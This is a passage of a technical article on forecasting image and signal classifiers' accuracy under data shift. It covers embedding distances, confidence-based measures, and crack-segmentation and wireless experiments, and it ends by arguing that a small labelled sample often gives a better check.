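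The line's forecast for Caltech was almost 14 points too low, although the network was more accurate on Caltech than on any other dataset. Caltech's photographs have plain backgrounds, which make the objects easy to recognise but look very different from the cluttered training photographs, so the Fréchet distance was large. Deng and Zheng suggest that the small network forecast the accuracy better because it could use the average embedding to recognise the plain backgrounds. If so, the best forecasts depended on how the data had changed as well as how much.

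Five datasets are too few to establish a typical error, and the three photograph datasets are an easy test. Their true accuracies are so close that always predicting 90% would have given an error of about 3.1 points, practically the same as the small network's, although nobody would have known in advance to choose 90%. The digit datasets are more informative because their accuracies differ so much, but there are only two of them.

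The approach also relies on the copies being altered in ways that resemble the changes that occur in practice. Deng and Zheng acknowledge that it would still predict an accuracy for a dataset with entirely different classes, and that the prediction would be wrong.

### Forecasts from the network's probabilities

Much of the later work forecasts accuracy from the network's class probabilities instead of distances between embeddings. One method, ATC, chooses a confidence threshold using labelled images from the original source. If the network classifies 90% of these images correctly, ATC sets the threshold so that its confidence is above it for 90% of them. The forecast for a new dataset is the share of its images above the same threshold. Another method subtracts the fall in average confidence from the original accuracy. If accuracy was 90% and average confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.80, the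 forecast is 75%.

Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 such measures in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*. They point out that a network can be confident in wrong predictions, for example when a change in the images makes it assign nearly all of them to a few classes. The measures that did best therefore combine confidence with how evenly the predictions spread over the classes.

The most reliable was the nuclear norm. It starts with a table P that has one row of class probabilities for each of the n images and one column for each of the K classes:

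score = (sum of the singular values of P) / √(min(n, K) × n)

The singular values measure how much the table contains along each of its independent directions. With two images and two classes:

| Probabilities for the two images | Score |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

Confident predictions of different classes score highest, confident predictions of the same class come next, and complete uncertainty scores lowest. But the first table gets a score of 1 whether both predictions are right or both are wrong. The score can also be too low for a dataset that contains mostly one class. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that such combined measures may work poorly when classes are severely imbalanced.

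They didn't include the Fréchet distance among the 12, so the comparison doesn't show how much better than it the nuclear norm would be. They describe the relation between accuracy and the difference between datasets as "often inconsistent", and note that some distance methods are slow because they need the training data. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and Tang (2025), in *ALSA*, likewise argue that similarity-based methods can require a lot of computation and be specific to one kind of data. Their alternative uses the class scores before the softmax, which retain information that the probabilities lose.

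### Distance and performance on road cracks

Individual images can also be compared with a whole training set. In *Revealing the Underlying Patterns*, Achara and Pandey (2023) did this for networks that mark cracks in photographs of road surfaces. They trained three networks on 260 images and tested them on four other crack datasets of 100 to 509 images each.

They measured distances between embeddings because distances between raw images are slow to compute and change with the lighting. They took the embeddings from one or more layers of each network and compressed them to 25 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. The distance from an image to the training set was the sum of its Euclidean distances to all 260 training images.

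The measure of performance was the F-score:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision and recall here measure how well the network marks crack pixels. A precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 give an F-score of about 0.62. Achara and Pandey split each dataset into the half nearer to the training data and the half farther away, and the table shows the F-score for each half in that order.

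| Dataset | UNet++ | DeepCrack | Adapted Segment Anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrackLS315 | 0.483, 0.444 | 0.346, 0.318 | 0.388, 0.400 |
| CRKWH100 | 0.567, 0.606 | 0.432, 0.464 | 0.392, 0.375 |
| GAPS | 0.353, 0.316 | 0.461, 0.391 | 0.249, 0.292 |
| Forest | 0.241, 0.061 | 0.625, 0.580 | 0.471, 0.330 |

They conclude that performance tends to fall with distance, but the evidence is mixed. The nearer half had the higher F-score in eight of the 12 comparisons, though a fair coin tossed 12 times gives at least eight heads about one time in five. The difference was large only on Forest, and only for two of the networks there.

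Distances between whole datasets predicted errors even less well for UNet++. On average, its embeddings of Forest were nearest to those of the training data and its embeddings of CRKWH100 were farthest, yet its F-scores were lowest on Forest and highest on CRKWH100. Cracks may be harder to find in some datasets than in others, and distance from the training data doesn't necessarily reflect that. The distances may also not be fully comparable, because Achara and Pandey computed a separate compression for each dataset.

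They then added one, three or seven distant images from each new dataset to the training data. UNet++ and the adapted Segment Anything network improved considerably, while DeepCrack hardly changed. They compared these results with those of networks trained on none of the new images, so the improvement doesn't show that distant images help more than random ones.

### Distance between wireless datasets

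The relation was much stronger in an experiment with simulated radio signals. Morais, Alikhani and colleagues (2026), in *Wireless Dataset Similarity*, divided a simulated university campus into 20 areas and treated each as a dataset. They trained a network on one area, tested it on another and recorded how much worse it performed there than in the area it was trained on. They did this for every pair of areas, then calculated the correlation between the loss of performance and the distance between the two datasets.

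In one task, the network compressed a description of the radio channel between an antenna and a phone to 32 numbers and then restored it. In another, it predicted which of 32 beams would reach the phone with the most power. Morais and colleagues measured distances both on the raw inputs and on compressed versions, either two numbers from UMAP or 32 from an autoencoder. Three of their distances were:

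- **Centroid distance:** the Euclidean distance between the averages of the two datasets.
- **Wasserstein distance:** how far points have to move on average to turn one dataset into the other. Turning the values 0 and 2 into 3 and 5 requires moving each by 3, so the distance is 3. The researchers computed this for each dimension and took the average.
- **Proxy A-distance:** how well a classifier can learn to tell which of the two datasets an example comes from.

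| Task and inputs to the distance | Centroid | Wasserstein | Proxy A-distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, raw | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Compression, UMAP | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Compression, autoencoder | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Beam prediction, raw | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Beam prediction, UMAP | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Beam prediction, autoencoder | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

Centroid distance was almost useless for beam prediction on the raw inputs, but on the compressed inputs it had a correlation of 0.79. Having fewer dimensions doesn't fully explain this, because principal component analysis with 32 dimensions gave only 0.05. UMAP and the autoencoder must have preserved differences that mattered for the task.

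UMAP works directly from the inputs, and the autoencoder is a separate network trained on data from all 20 areas, so neither uses the embedding of the network under test. The results therefore support measuring distance in a well-chosen compressed space, but they don't show that a network's own embeddings would work as well.

For a third task, predicting whether the phone has a direct line of sight to the antenna, the centroid distance after UMAP had a correlation of only 0.47. A distance that compares examples with the same label, and adds a penalty for labels that occur in only one dataset, raised a similar figure to 0.78. This distance requires labels for both datasets. It could help someone choose which labelled dataset to train on, but anyone with a trained network and labels for the new data can measure the network's accuracy directly.

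A correlation of 0.79 means that a straight line accounts for about 62% of the variation in the loss of performance, but it doesn't show how many percentage points off a particular forecast would be. The 20 areas are also all on one simulated campus and share one base station, so they differ in fewer ways than datasets from different cities would.

### Equal distances with different accuracies

The results are mixed because distance measures how much the embeddings have changed, and the change affects accuracy only when it moves inputs across a boundary between classes.

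Suppose a classifier uses only the first of two coordinates and labels an image "cat" if it is negative and "dog" if it is positive. Two familiar photographs of cats have the embeddings (−1, 0) and (−2, 1). A new camera shifts the embeddings of both by 3 in one direction:

| Shift | New embeddings | Fréchet distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 along the second coordinate | (−1, 3) and (−2, 4) | 9 | 100% |
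| 3 along the first | (2, 0) and (1, 1) | 9 | 0% |
| −3 along the first | (−4, 0) and (−5, 1) | 9 | 100% |

The first shift doesn't change the predictions, because the classifier doesn't use the second coordinate. The second shift flips every label. The third moves the cats farther from the dogs and makes them easier to classify, much as plain backgrounds did for the objects in Caltech. The Fréchet distance is 9 in all three cases, so no formula based on that distance alone can correctly predict all three accuracies.

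In a real network, most directions resemble the second coordinate. The prediction depends only on the differences between class scores, such as

z₂ − z₁ = (w₂ − w₁) · h + b₂ − b₁

With 12 classes, the differences between the first class's score and the other 11 scores determine the differences between all other pairs, so at most 11 independent directions of the embedding can affect the prediction. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 entries, which leaves at least 2,037 independent directions in which the embeddings can shift without changing any predicted label.

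Measuring distance only along the 11 directions that matter would deal with the first row of the table, but the other two rows would still have the same distance. Forecasts from altered copies work when real changes push the embeddings in roughly the same directions as artificial changes, because accuracy then falls with distance in roughly the same way.

### Unfamiliar inputs in a familiar cluster

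Distance can also be small when the predictions are wrong. Suppose a network trained on photographs of cows in meadows and camels in deserts has learned to tell them apart by the background. It would give a photograph of a horse in a meadow nearly the same embedding as the cows and label it a cow. On a dataset of such photographs, the accuracy would be 0%, even though the Fréchet distance to the training images of cows could be close to 0.

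Measuring distance only along the directions that affect the prediction would make this problem worse, because the horse's embedding may differ from those of cows only along the other directions.

The problem was common in the ImageNet experiments. Even with the contrastive network, the method accepted 59% of the photographs from Places as familiar. ImageNet has none of their classes, so every label the network gave them was wrong. Sun and colleagues also prove that their score can match the best possible rule for rejecting unfamiliar inputs. But the proof assumes that these inputs are equally likely to land anywhere outside the regions crowded with known data, which is not true of inputs like the horse that landed among the cows.

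Another network's embeddings may reveal the difference, as CLIP's did for some failing subgroups. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that forecasts based only on the network under test become less reliable as the data change, and adds guidance from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. However, another network will also represent differences that don't affect the classifier, so its distances may raise more false alarms.

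Distance to the training data can't reveal a change in the correct labels if the inputs stay the same, whichever embedding is used. For example, if a hospital adopts a stricter definition of a disease, the network will give the same outputs for the same scans, but more of them may be wrong. Any forecast of errors made without labels must therefore assume something about how the new data relate to the old, as *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) also notes.

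### Checking a forecast with a few labels

Labelling a small random sample avoids most of these assumptions. If the true accuracy is p and someone labels n random inputs, the typical error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

When accuracy is estimated from 100 labels, the standard error is 4 percentage points if the true accuracy is 80%, less than half the error of Deng and Zheng's straight line on either digits or photographs. It is at most 5 points whatever the true accuracy, and it doesn't depend on how the new data differ from the training data.

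Forecasts from distance are therefore most useful when even 100 labels are too expensive, or when the data change so often that someone would have to label a new sample every week. These forecasts rely on errors being more common among distant inputs, which an occasional labelled sample can test.
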